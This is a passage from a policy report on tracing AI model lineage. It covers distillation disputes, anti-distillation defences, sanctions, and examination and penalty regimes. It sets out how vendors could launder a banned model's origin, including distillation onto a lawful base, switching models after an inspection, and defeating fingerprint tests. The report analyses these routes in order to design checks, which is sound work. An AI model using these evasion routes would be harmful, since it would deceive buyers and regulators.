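If the accusations are right, some lineages are longer than documented. If Claude's answers were used to train Kimi K2.5, Cursor's Composer 2 would descend from Claude under any definition that counts distillation through several generations, though Cursor might have had no way to know.

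### Replies and counter-accusations

The accused companies have said little that anyone could check. DeepSeek's statement in *Nature* concerned OpenAI's answers and came before Anthropic's accusation. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters. Lichtenberg (2026) treats the February dispute as part of a longer argument over where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. Chinese officials have mostly defended themselves by calling distillation a standard technique. They did so at talks in Chengdu in July, according to AsiaOne, where they also said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

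For the November investigation, Reuters looked for evidence outside the American companies' logs, reviewing more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents. Alibaba researchers, for example, described in April 2025 how they used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. An earlier Reuters review, summarised in *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents and found widespread distillation among researchers with military links.

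These documents are good evidence because the people who wrote them had no reason to invent the practice. They show that distillation is common in China and that some developers record it openly. They do not confirm the covert campaigns in Anthropic's reports, since most of the published projects are small. An easy first step for any investigator would be to read what a company's own researchers have written.

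China has made the same accusation against American companies. On 27 July its commerce ministry said that "many American artificial intelligence enterprises" had distilled Chinese models, as CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports. The ministry prefaced the claim with "it is understood that" and did not cite logs to support it. The claim is still plausible, because the leading Chinese models are free to download. The distillation may also have been legitimate, since DeepSeek, for example, released R1 under a licence that expressly allows others to distil it.

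### Making answers harder to learn from

Providers can try to prevent distillation instead of proving it later. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data that distillers collect by around 90% to 99%.

The main target is the reasoning that Claude writes before it answers, which is more useful to a student model than the answer alone. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site, reports results from Anthropic's own tests. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The second student scored 8.6 points lower but may still have learned a great deal.

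Measures against distillation also affect honest customers. Anthropic says on an undated help page that new accounts can no longer edit the conversation around Claude's reasoning on several models, and that on the newest models this restriction applies to all accounts that connect by software. It acknowledges that such editing has legitimate uses. A classifier also blocks suspicious requests, with a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to 许. At that rate, up to 10,000 of every ten million honest requests could be wrongly blocked. Anthropic also says it has given up meaningful revenue by turning away distillers, who are paying customers.

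There are signs that defences against distillation work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its November target for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, and cites an unnamed person who blames the delay partly on these defences. If that is right, it also suggests that distillation matters a good deal to some Chinese laboratories. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

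These measures help a lineage regime by reducing the number of undeclared student models, but they don't identify the existing ones. They may also push more developers towards second-hand transcripts, which are harder to trace.

### Sanctions, and who could prove the case

In April 2026, Representative Bill Huizenga proposed a bill, H.R. 8283, against foreign companies that copy American models. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a draft that would have the government identify entities in China and Russia that use improper "query-and-copy techniques". The government would then consider adding them to the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts access to American goods and technology, and imposing sanctions under a 1977 law on economic emergencies.

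Identifying an entity in this way requires proving who was behind the queries, but not that any model learned from the answers. This suits the available evidence, because American providers have logs of the queries but lack the suspected model's training data. The Entity List already uses a similarly modest standard, under which officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that a company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests.

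The case for sanctions is that a provider can do little alone. If Anthropic bans an account opened under a false name, the reseller opens another, but a penalty on the parent company is harder to avoid. Anthropic made this argument about Alibaba in a June letter to lawmakers, in which it counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. It noted that Alibaba's shares trade in New York and that the company does business in the United States.

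Uren agrees that penalties on named companies look more promising than general measures, but doubts that Washington will impose them. In mid-June, Reuters reported that the government had planned to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on the Entity List, but held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing. Uren also thinks the grey market is too profitable to dismantle, and that resellers would simply adapt to anything short of an outright ban.

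The procedure may also be unfair to accused companies. The government would rely heavily on logs from their competitors, which have good reasons to keep their detection methods secret, so the accused could hardly check the case against them. China could also copy the procedure and sanction American firms based on accusations from DeepSeek or Alibaba. Requiring an independent examiner to inspect the logs before any listing would reduce both problems but cause some delay.

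Neither proposal would help a buyer find out whether an American product was trained on a banned Chinese model's outputs, which is the direction Section 1651 would cover. The evidence in that direction is much worse. If a contractor had paid for DeepSeek's own service, the logs would be in China, and DeepSeek would have no interest in helping the Pentagon. If the contractor had downloaded the weights and run them on its own computers, as Elm's vendor probably did with Dogwood, there would be no outside log. The evidence would be the contractor's saved answers, its scripts and perhaps its computing bills, which a buyer would see only if the contract required the contractor to keep them and hand them over.

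## How false origins pass each kind of check

Declaring an acceptable origin for a model whose real origin is forbidden or undisclosed is a form of laundering, and most of the ways to do it have precedents in the mineral, diamond and timber trades. Anyone who wants to hide a model's parent can pick a method that avoids whichever check the buyer uses. For example, fine-tuning a banned model leaves traces in the weights, while distilling it in private leaves no outside log.

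### Old routes in a new trade

If the government has banned Alder's maker, the simplest way for the start-up behind Birch to hide its model's origin is to name a lawful base model instead, just as Lumber Liquidators declared Russian oak as Welsh oak. But an inspector can still find Alder's weights in Birch's file.

Leaving out the origin evades checks more easily for models than for goods. Customs officers can stop a parcel of diamonds that has no certificate, but nobody stops a model download for missing paperwork. Missing paperwork is also too common to look suspicious. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) audited 124,278 chains running from a dataset through a model to an application. Only 3.2% of the models labelled with a permissive licence included both the full licence text and a notice naming the rights holder. Even where a model had both, only 5.75% of the links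 to applications preserved the notice. Losing these notices removes an easy clue to a model's origin because they name a developer, although they are not lineage records.

Diamonds from the Central African Republic got genuine papers by passing through dealers in neighbouring countries. A model can also pass through an intermediary, such as a stranger who uploads it again under a new name. Intermediaries hide less about a model's origin than about a mineral's, since minerals often go through a smelter on the way. Copying a model's file doesn't change its weights, so an inspector who has the file can ignore everyone who copied it.

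Mixing is also easier to undo in models than in diamonds. An inspector who has the files of every model in a merge can estimate each one's share, whereas no expert can sort a mixed parcel of diamonds by origin.

Transformation affects the evidence of origin differently for models than for goods. Smelting destroys the evidence of where ore came from, and the smelter has to do it anyway. Long further training of a model is expensive and has left the weights recognisable in the cases that researchers have tested. Distillation leaves no copied weights, because the developer trains a new model on another model's answers. Physical goods have no equivalent, since a manufacturer can't make a capacitor from a description of tantalum.

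A distiller can also reword those answers before training on them. *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026) uses the term "data laundering" for training on reworded versions of protected text and then denying any use of the originals. It proposes that the text's owner test the model with similarly reworded passages, because the model will have memorized the versions it was trained on. To do this, the owner first has to work out how the developer changed the text.

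A hospital can use Elm as a service for years without ever holding the model file. Physical goods have no close parallel, since a furniture shop cannot sell a table without handing over the wood.

### When the service runs something else

Researchers have already caught services apparently substituting one model for another. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of access to well-known models, whose addresses appeared in the code of 187 research papers. Fifteen of them belonged to individuals who did not clearly identify themselves.

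The researchers then tested 24 model offerings from three of the services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test for the advertised model, and three more differed substantially from the official version. On one set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got about 84% right through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers. Technical faults could explain some poor results, and a fingerprint that matches another model is evidence of substitution but not proof. The researchers chose the three services partly for their popularity, so the failure rate may not apply to the other 14.

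These resellers had a reason to pass off a cheap model as an expensive one. A vendor could use the same trick to pass off a banned model as a permitted one. It could also run the permitted model during an inspection and switch back afterwards, which is why Zhang, Jiang and colleagues warn that a pass in one period is no evidence of which model will answer later requests.

A provider can substitute another company's model for only some customers. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI relayed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days, and that DeepSeek selected some of the requests it relayed according to the software the customer was using. An inspector with an ordinary account might never have seen the substitution. Dellinger (2026), in *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot AI Over Anthropic's Claims*, cites a report that China's internet regulator is investigating both companies over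 the alleged relaying. If the regulator can obtain their routing records, it could establish whether they relayed the requests, which no outside query test can do.

### Seven routes against five checks

The table splits transformation into long further training and distillation because the checks work very differently on the two. "Stopped" means a check would normally expose the false origin, "weakened" means it would catch some cases or make the route harder, and "open" means it would make little difference. The evidence rating in brackets is strong if the result follows from how the check works or several studies support it, fair if the result rests on a few experiments or cases, and thin if it is mostly inference.

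The table assumes that sellers must answer questions about lineage, a signed record includes a training log, and the banned parent is an open-weight model. For weight comparison, it also assumes that the inspector has the suspect model's file, unless the seller offers the model only as a service.

| Route | Supplier declaration | Signed record | Weight comparison | Query test | Provider logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
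| False declaration | Open: the seller is the only source (strong) | Weakened: the seller must also forge a log (fair) | Stopped: copied weights stay recognisable (strong) | Weakened: finds most descendants but accuses some unrelated models (fair) | Open: running a downloaded model leaves no provider log (strong) |
| Silence | Weakened: a compulsory question forces the seller to answer or lie (fair) | Weakened: the gap is visible, but honest sellers have gaps too (strong) | Stopped: the test needs no declaration (strong) | Weakened: same errors as above (fair) | Open: no provider log (strong) |
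| Intermediary | Open: the seller may honestly not know (strong) | Weakened: a missing link is visible, but not what came before it (fair) | Stopped: a change of owner leaves the weights alone (strong) | Weakened: same errors as above (fair) | Weakened: logs may identify only a reseller (fair) |
| Merging | Open: the seller can omit an ingredient (strong) | Weakened: an inspector can repeat a declared recipe but not a hidden one (fair) | Weakened: estimating shares requires every ingredient's file (fair) | Weakened: can find several parents, but only small models have been tested (fair) | Open: merging sends no queries (strong) |
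| Long further training | Open: the seller can claim to have started from scratch (strong) | Weakened: the log must hide the starting weights (fair) | Stopped at the lengths tested so far (fair) | Weakened: answers probably drift from the parent's (thin) | Open: no provider log (strong) |
| Distillation into fresh weights | Open: the seller can call the answers its own data (strong) | Open: a log shows which text was used, not who wrote it (strong) | Open: there are no copied weights (strong) | Open: a similar style has many possible causes (fair) | Weakened: logs show who asked, not who trained, and exist only if the teacher ran as a service (fair) |
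| Sale as a service | Open: the buyer cannot see what is running (strong) | Open: the signature covers a file the buyer never gets (strong) | Open: there is no file to compare (strong) | Weakened: a pass covers only the requests tested (fair) | Weakened: logs reveal only requests relayed to another provider (fair) |

Weight comparison is the only check that completely blocks any of these routes, and it requires access to the model's weights. Requiring sellers to give an inspector their weights would therefore do more against most of these routes than a longer questionnaire, though it would do nothing about distillation.

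Provider logs are the only check in the table that makes distillation harder, and distillers have learned to work around them. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA issued a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory names six companies and describes how they spread requests across accounts, cloud services and resellers. The advisory accuses Moonshot AI of distilling 18 American models. If so, even a provider with perfect records would see only part of the campaign. An article on Just Security concludes that providers' technical defences have proved insufficient and argues for sanctions and other legal measures.

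The ratings for tests mostly apply to sellers who aren't trying to defeat them. Studies of deliberate evasion have found that people who know a fingerprint test's details can often defeat it, as Hu and colleagues did with LLMPrint. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) reports weaknesses common to several schemes.

### A market of 10,000 models

Suppose an online marketplace lists 10,000 models whose makers declare them independent, but 300 of them descend from a banned model. A regulator runs a query test on all of them. The test catches 85% of the descendants and wrongly flags 1% of the independent models, roughly in line with the better published results.

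True flags: 300 × 0.85 = 255

False flags: 9,700 × 0.01 = 97

Share of flags that are right: 255 ÷ (255 + 97) ≈ 72%

So more than a quarter of the developers under suspicion would be innocent. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Derived models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 255 | 97 | 72% | 45 |
| False positive rate of 5% | 255 | 485 | 34% | 45 |
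| 100 of the 300 are distilled, and recall for those is 20% | 190 | 97 | 66% | 110 |
| 20 banned models to compare with, not one | 255 | About 1,770 | 13% | 45 |

The 20% recall for distilled models is a guess, because nobody has a good measurement. The test set for Stemma, the exam-question method, included "distilled" models, but Zhang and colleagues describe these as versions of the base model trained further on a teacher's answers. Because these models started from the base model's weights, Stemma's success with them is little evidence of how it would do on a student like Elm, which started from random weights.

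The last row assumes that the regulator runs 20 tests on each model and that their errors are independent. A model with a truthfully declared origin then has an 18% chance of failing at least one. Nikolić and colleagues avoid most of this problem by first finding the closest candidate and then running a single corrected set of comparisons. They also found that naming one suspected parent in advance raised precision to nearly 100%, because a false match would then have to be with that model. These tests are therefore better for following up a tip than for searching a whole market.

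The share of correct flags also depends on how common cheating is. At a false positive rate of 1%, most flags would be wrong if fewer than about 1.2% of the models were secretly derived. A regulator can't know the proportion of secretly derived models in advance, and an effective ban should lower it, which would make a flag from the same test less reliable as evidence.

A clean result is also informative. Before the test, a model picked at random had a 3% chance of being secretly derived. Among the 9,648 models that pass, the chance is about 0.5%, or 1.1% if a third of the derived models were distilled. But cheats can choose how they derive a model. If 200 of the 300 derived models were distilled instead of 100, the number that passed undetected would rise from 110 to 175 with the same test.

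### Using a flag to ask questions

A flag that is correct 72% of the time is too weak to justify a penalty but strong enough to justify a letter asking for the training log. Suppose the regulator writes to all 352 flagged developers, 90% of the 97 honest ones have records that clear them, and 10% of the other 255 forge records well enough to pass. That leaves about 230 derived models and 10 independent ones, so 96% of the remaining flags are correct. If only half of the honest developers had kept good records, just over 80% would be correct. The benefit depends on developers knowing, before they train a model, that someone may ask for its log.

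The regulator could also ask for the weights. A weight comparison would clear nearly all honest developers, with far fewer errors than a second query test, which might repeat the first one's mistakes. But it would also clear any distilled models that the query test had flagged. Under a definition that includes distillation, the inspector would still have to look at the training data.

The plagiarism accusation against Upstage in South Korea shows how quickly a developer can use records to respond when a model's origin is questioned. The accusation came on 1 January 2026, Upstage held a public session the next day, and the accuser apologized the day after that, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. About 70 people from industry and government attended the session and some 2,000 watched online, according to Digital Today.

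The accuser admitted going public before doing further checks, and gave the model's national importance as the reason. A private request would have produced the same evidence with less harm to Upstage, but nobody outside the company would have seen that evidence, and Upstage would have had less reason to answer within a day. A regulator could get both advantages by asking privately, setting a deadline and publishing the outcome.

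### What stays open when the checks are combined

Suppose a buyer demands a declaration, a training log, the weights for an inspector, and regular query tests to check that the service still runs the inspected model. Lying about a fine-tune then becomes very risky. Merging and long further training also become hard to hide, at least if the banned model's weights are public, but three gaps remain.

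The largest gap is distillation onto a lawful base. A vendor downloads a permitted open-weight model and fine-tunes it on answers from a banned model running on the vendor's own computers. The vendor truthfully declares the permitted parent, the weight comparison confirms it, and the log correctly records where training started. The vendor misstates or omits only the source of the answers. DeepSeek openly used the same method to make its six smaller R1 models, fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on answers from R1, which shows that the method produces useful models.

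Inspecting the training data could narrow this gap. If the vendor says that a permitted model wrote the answers, the inspector can calculate how probable the answers are under that model and under the banned one. A model usually assigns a higher probability to its own writing than to another model's, so a large sample might show which model wrote the answers. Rewording them would weaken this evidence. Nobody seems to have measured how well this comparison would work as a lineage check.

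Comparing models also fails when the inspector has no copy of the parent. If a developer obtained another company's private weights through a leak or an undisclosed deal, a comparison with every public model would find no match. The inspector would then have to rely mainly on the training log, and researchers have forged training logs that passed the available checks.

A service can also switch models after its inspection. Suppose it sends 1% of requests to an undeclared model. An inspector who sends 300 ordinary-looking requests has a 95% chance of receiving at least one answer from that model, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. But one answer seldom identifies a model, and the chance of detection is lower if the service chooses which customers to divert. Checking the servers directly would be more reliable than querying the service from outside.

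### What laundering costs

Training a model like Alder from scratch, instead of laundering one, would cost about $2.3 million in computing, as calculated earlier. The next table compares the laundering routes with that figure. The distillation row assumes 800,000 answers averaging 5,000 tokens each, at $2 per million tokens.

| Route | Computing cost | Share of the cost of training afresh | Likely result under the combined checks |
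|---|---|---|---|
| False declaration or silence about an unchanged model | Nothing | 0% | Caught |
| Merge | A few dollars | Almost 0% | Usually caught if the ingredients are public |
| Light fine-tune on 10 billion tokens | $3,750 | 0.2% | Caught |
| Distillation onto a lawful base | $9,500 | 0.4% | Usually missed |
| Further training on 2 trillion tokens | $750,000 | 33% | Probably caught |

Nikolić and colleagues argue that cost limits evasion, because changing a model enough to hide its parent would cost nearly as much as training one from scratch. This holds for copied weights, since a developer could spend a third of the cost of a new model on further training and the result would still be recognisable as a descendant. It does not hold for distillation, which escapes more checks and costs less than a hundredth as much as training a new model.

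Selling the model as a service adds very little to these costs, since a vendor that offers online access already pays for the servers. But the vendor loses customers who insist on having the model file. If large buyers such as governments insisted on it, selling the model as a service could become the most expensive route.

Training a competitive model costs more in practice than the computing for one successful run. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) puts the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million. It ranks this model, from a Korean start-up with fewer than 30 people, as the best open-weight model made outside China at the time. The model page for Upstage's *Solar Open 2* lists 2 million hours on Nvidia's B200 chips, which would cost $6 million at $3 an hour and probably more at market prices.

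Kan and colleagues conclude that a nearly state-of-the-art open model costs less than most people think, and that any major country could afford one. A large defence contractor could too, so a fairly modest risk of getting caught might persuade it to train its own model or buy a lawful one. A small start-up may never be able to raise $15 million, so it is much more tempted to cheat.

Developers who distil frontier models also save more than computing power. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) describes a White House warning that distillation delivers capabilities at a fraction of the cost, and Anthropic says it also takes a fraction of the development time. Both have an interest in making the problem look serious, but a developer without a leading laboratory's staff and methods might be unable to build a comparable model without distillation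 on any budget it could afford.

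## Who would check, at what point and with what penalty

Someone needs the right to examine a seller's records and weights, and a reason to report the result honestly. For tin and tantalum, auditors can do most of this work at a few hundred smelters. No stage in making AI models is quite equivalent, though base-model developers, hosting platforms, cloud providers and large buyers each have some of the features that make smelters useful places to audit.

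### Looking for a smelter

| Possible checkpoint | How many there are | What they can see | How a seller gets around them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developers | About two dozen for the leading open models | Their own weights and training records | Download the model without contacting them |
| Hosting platforms | One dominant site and several smaller ones | Every public file, and any parent the uploader names | Pass the file on privately, or sell only a service |
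| Cloud providers | Three companies with most of the market | The customer, the bill and the chips used, but seldom what is in the files | Train on chips the seller owns |
| Large buyers | A few very large government departments and thousands of companies | Whatever the contract lets them inspect | Sell to somebody else |

Very few organisations develop base models, and most new derived models come from a handful of families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) lists 24 organisations behind the leading open language models, compared with 301 smelters in the conflict-minerals data. Among new fine-tunes and adaptations whose uploaders named a parent, 69% started from Alibaba's Qwen and 11% from Meta's models in February 2026. An auditor who visited Alibaba could learn how it trained Qwen. But Alibaba probably knows little more than the public does about the models built on Qwen, which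 number at least 170,000 according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site.

Hugging Face is the best place to look for those models. It hosts more than three million, but 2,875 models accounted for 49.6% of downloads between June 2020 and August 2025 (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, *Economies of Open Intelligence*, 2025).

The platform could also compare every new upload with known base models. It gained about two million repositories in the first ten months of 2026, some of which hold data or applications. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool takes about two minutes per model on a laptop:

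2,000,000 × 2 minutes ≈ 67,000 hours

Ten laptops could do this in just over nine months, so they would keep up with the uploads. The tool compares each upload with only 37 base models, but even if expanding the collection to 1,500 made each check forty times slower, about 400 laptops would be enough. Hugging Face could then put a notice on Cedar's page that its weights resemble Alder's, giving the hosting firm a warning it doesn't get today.

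However, Elm would never appear in such a scan, because its vendor doesn't upload it. Lambert and Brand point out that some models spread through other sites, and that a company can download a model once and run it privately from then on.

Hugging Face may also lose its neutrality. Nvidia has confirmed that it is buying the company and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027 (Tech.eu, *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face*, 2026). Nvidia publishes its own open models, so it would be checking its competitors' models. The US Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI (Stan, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, 2026).

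A few groups convert popular models into formats that run more efficiently, often on ordinary computers. Their position in the chain is the closest to that of smelters in mineral supply chains. Longpre and colleagues found that three of these groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. But nobody has to use them, since anyone can do the same conversion with free software.

Cloud providers would notice a customer training a large base model, at least from the size of the bill. They would hardly notice the light fine-tune described earlier, and they can't see merges done on home computers.

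Buyers can learn little about a model's lineage by themselves, but they can refuse to pay. A hospital can require an examination of Elm as a condition of its contract, which neither Hugging Face nor Alder's maker could do.

The OECD describes a control point as a key point of "visibility, leverage or transformation". A smelter is all three. With AI models, platforms have the visibility, buyers have the leverage, and almost anyone can transform a model. A lineage regime would therefore have to divide the work between developers and platforms, which would supply the models to compare against, and large buyers, which would require the comparison.

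### Examining weights that stay secret

Elm's vendor keeps Elm's weights private, since anyone with a copy could sell the same assistant. An examiner could still inspect them in several ways:

- **At an accredited laboratory.** The vendor sends the laboratory the whole file. The laboratory can run every available test, and a second examiner can repeat the work years later with better methods. But the laboratory then holds a complete copy of the product, and a collection of many companies' secret models would attract thieves.
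- **On the vendor's own machines.** The examiner brings the software and the reference models, and only the scores leave the building. This reveals very little, but the vendor could load an innocent model for the visit. The examiner therefore records the file's hash, sends a few hundred prompts to both the file and the live service, and compares the token probabilities. These should agree closely but not perfectly, because different chips round numbers differently.
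- **Through a deposited fingerprint.** The vendor deposits a small summary of the weights when it releases the model. Half a million sampled weights fill one megabyte, while Alder's whole file is 60,000 times larger, so nobody could rebuild a model from the sample. The deposit should also include measurements that survive reordering of the hidden units, such as singular values. If researchers later find a flaw in the method, the examiner can't go back to the weights.

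A visit to the vendor seems the best choice for most purchases, as long as the examiner takes the model's fingerprint while there. A vendor that calculates the fingerprint itself could use the wrong model. To guard against rigged machines, the examiner could bring a computer, keep it offline and wipe it before leaving.

All of these methods need a reference collection of base models, which would be cheap to store. If the roughly 1,500 leading open models that Lambert and Brand track were each as large as Alder, they would fill 90 terabytes and cost about $1,800 a month to store at the price used earlier. If they averaged ten times that size, storage would cost about $18,000 a month.

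Choosing the keeper is harder. A public standards laboratory would be more neutral than a platform owned by Nvidia, and laboratories in several countries could hold identical copies so that no government controlled the only copy. The keeper should retain models that their developers later withdraw, and it needs legal permission to hold banned models for comparison.

Closed models would be the main gap in the collection. Many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from an American security think tank. A large buyer could ask these developers for a fingerprint instead of the weights, and might get it.

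### Paying the examiner and punishing lies

If sellers choose and pay their own examiners, strict examiners lose business. In a study published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy at factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned pollution auditors to factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. Government buyers could pay for examiners of AI models in the same way.

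An examiner has to ask about decisions as well as paperwork. Just Security's critique of mineral audits recommends testing how a company applied its procedures to specific purchases. At Elm's vendor, the examiner would ask who chose Dogwood and what they did when its page listed no parent model.

The False Claims Act already provides the main penalty for false declarations to the US government. A contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a vendor can't protect itself by refusing to look. Suppose a military hospital pays $400,000 for Elm under a rule that bans all descendants of Alder. If the vendor hid that Elm descends from Alder and a court treated the whole price as lost, the vendor would owe $1.2 million plus the per-claim penalty.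 An employee who reports the fraud can usually claim between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. This reward may be the best tool against secret distillation, because the vendor's own engineers know which model's answers they collected.

The act works only if the vendor has made a clear statement that somebody can prove false. Friedman and Leiserson argue that contract and false-claims law can support suppliers' statements about their components if the requirements are clear enough. They also want suppliers to record "known unknowns", such as a model that an unknown party has modified. Without that option on the form, Elm's vendor would have to guess at Dogwood's parent or lose the sale.

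A *due care* standard, as in the Lacey Act, would also cover careless vendors. The care required could depend on the firm's size and the warning signs. For Elm's vendor, due care might mean asking about Dogwood, reading its configuration file, running a free comparison tool and keeping the results.

Kobes and colleagues explain that contractors can ask for a waiver under Section 1532, the ban on DeepSeek's models, if they show that no reasonable alternative exists and that they have adequately reduced the risk. A vendor that chose a banned model because it was cheap would probably fail the first condition. Still, a vendor has to disclose what the model is to apply, so waivers give it some reason to be open.

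Existing law does less for a vendor that discovers a problem later. Kobes and colleagues say voluntary disclosure may reduce the risk of exclusion from government contracts. Under the False Claims Act, a court can reduce damages from triple to double if the contractor reports within 30 days of learning the facts, cooperates fully and comes forward before any case has begun. On the hospital's contract, double damages would still be $800,000. A vendor that honestly didn't know about Alder owes nothing under the act for its earlier invoices, but it might hesitate to report what it has found because doing so could put the contract at risk.

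A stronger safe harbour would let such a vendor replace the model within, say, 90 days without a fine or a ban on future contracts. It should exclude vendors that knew from the start or reported only after an examiner asked. It would also need some confidentiality, since Airbnb was investigated despite being open about using Qwen.

### When buyers avoid every open-weight model

Suppose instead that the law penalised any hidden banned ancestor, however carefully the vendor had checked. A vendor that needs a billion tokens of output a year could use an open-weight model or a closed one. 凤凰网 gives prices of $4.40 per million tokens for the open GLM-5.2 and $50 for Claude Fable 5. If a lawful open model costs as little as GLM-5.2, the vendor saves $45,600 a year by using it. But if it thinks there is a 5% chance that the model has a banned ancestor and that somebody will find out, its expected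 penalty is

0.05 × $1,200,000 = $60,000

so it would choose the closed model. The open one makes sense only if the risk is below 3.8%. Under a due care standard, the vendor could pay for an examination, perhaps $8,000, and still save $37,600.

The first draft of GSA's contract clause shows how a rule can push risk onto small firms. According to the law firm Thompson Hine's client notice, *Government Increases Compliance Obligations for Contractors Providing or Using AI*, contractors would have been responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance. They would also have paid reasonable decommissioning costs if an agency ended the contract over a breach. A small vendor can't audit a large AI company, so it would probably choose a well-known supplier and trust that it complied. Buyers that switched from open-weight to closed models might know less about lineage, because outsiders can at least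 compare the open ones.

The argument in Washington is mostly about Chinese models. In a letter that Semafor published, Senator Tom Cotton urged a ban for agencies and contractors, arguing that Chinese open-weight models may contain backdoors and that "auditing produces limited assurances". His point about auditing is fair, since nobody can prove that a model has no backdoor. But a ban that covers derived models also depends on audits to identify them. Auditing a model's lineage is at least easier than searching for an unknown backdoor.

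Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution takes the opposite view, calling it "ultimately impossible" to ban models whose weights are free on the internet, according to Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, which reproduces part of a CNBC report. He says an attempt could raise free-speech problems, but thinks the government could restrict what its agencies and contractors use. This seems right. Customs officers can't stop a download, but a hospital can refuse to buy a product, and a lineage rule needs only that power to refuse. Private users would remain free to run any model they like.

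A broad rule could still remove many useful products. In Lambert and Brand's data, 70% of new derived models in February 2026 came from Chinese base models. There are American alternatives, at least among large models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which attracted 17 to 20 times the downloads expected for their size and age. Cotton wants the government to support an American open ecosystem, and an aide to the House investigation told CNBC that the committees are asking whether the country has a sufficient strategy for one. A government that wants a ban without driving buyers away from open models altogether should probably make sure alternatives exist first.

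### The OECD's voluntary guidance

The OECD's guidance for AI companies, published on 19 February 2026, treats leaving a supplier as a last resort. A company should normally keep working with the supplier while it fixes the problem, or suspend the relationship in the meantime. The OECD accepts that some suppliers, including developers of general-purpose AI, are difficult or impossible to leave. In that case the company should keep monitoring the supplier and consider explaining publicly why it stayed. Congo's honest miners might have kept more customers if electronics companies had followed similar advice in 2011.

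The guidance applies to everyone from computing providers to ordinary businesses that use AI, so it would cover both Elm's vendor and the hospital. It suggests a short questionnaire for every new AI system, followed by closer study of the risky ones. Small firms can share the cost through industry groups, and companies can give sensitive information to a trusted body instead of publishing it. That could suit a vendor willing to name its base model to an examiner but not to its rivals.

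However, it is a weak way to trace lineage. It doesn't define "derived model" or set an error rate for tests. People can complain to National Contact Points, government offices that promote the OECD's standards and mediate disputes, but these offices can't fine anyone. The advice to concentrate on control points also fits lineage poorly, since checking Alder's maker reveals nothing about Birch or Cedar. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, says the text fails to identify many of AI's risks to people and the environment, but calls it a useful resource.

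The AI guidance may be most useful as a description of due care, which is how the minerals guidance came to be used under the Dodd-Frank Act. A lineage law could refer to the AI guidance and add the definition, tests and penalties it lacks.

### From declaration to appeal

The hospital's purchase of Elm could go as follows, if the law banned Alder's maker and counted deliberate distillation as descent:

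1. **Declaration.** The vendor lists Elm's base model, any merged models and any teachers, with hashes. It writes that Elm started from random weights, that Dogwood wrote its two million training answers, and that Dogwood's parent is unknown.
2. **Document check.** The hospital compares the declaration with Elm's configuration file, licences and training dates. It sees that Dogwood's page names no parent and sends the case to an examiner.
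3. **Examination.** A public fund assigns and pays the examiner, who visits the vendor. Elm's weights match nothing in the reference collection, as they should. The examiner reruns a sample of the questions through Dogwood with the vendor's recorded settings and gets mostly the same answers, which supports the declaration. Then the examiner downloads Dogwood, compares its layers with the collection and finds Alder.
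4. **Decision.** A named official has 30 days to approve the purchase, grant a waiver, or give the vendor time to replace the model. Because the vendor declared Dogwood honestly, it gets 90 days to retrain Elm with a lawful teacher.
5. **Repeat tests.** After the purchase, the examiner queries the service at unannounced times and compares it with the file from the visit.
6. **Appeal.** If the vendor disputes a finding, it receives the scores, including those of unrelated control models. A second examiner repeats the work with a different method. Secret test questions go only to an independent expert, so that the vendor can't train Elm to evade them.

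Dogwood's file is public, so nobody has to contact the hosting firm or the hobbyist. The vendor also learns something it could not have found out by asking its supplier.

The next table gives the vendor's costs, assuming that a day of its staff's time costs $800. The numbers of days are rough guesses.

| Step | Failure in an earlier regime that it addresses | Vendor's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Suppliers listed every smelter they used, not those behind one product | 3 days, $2,400 |
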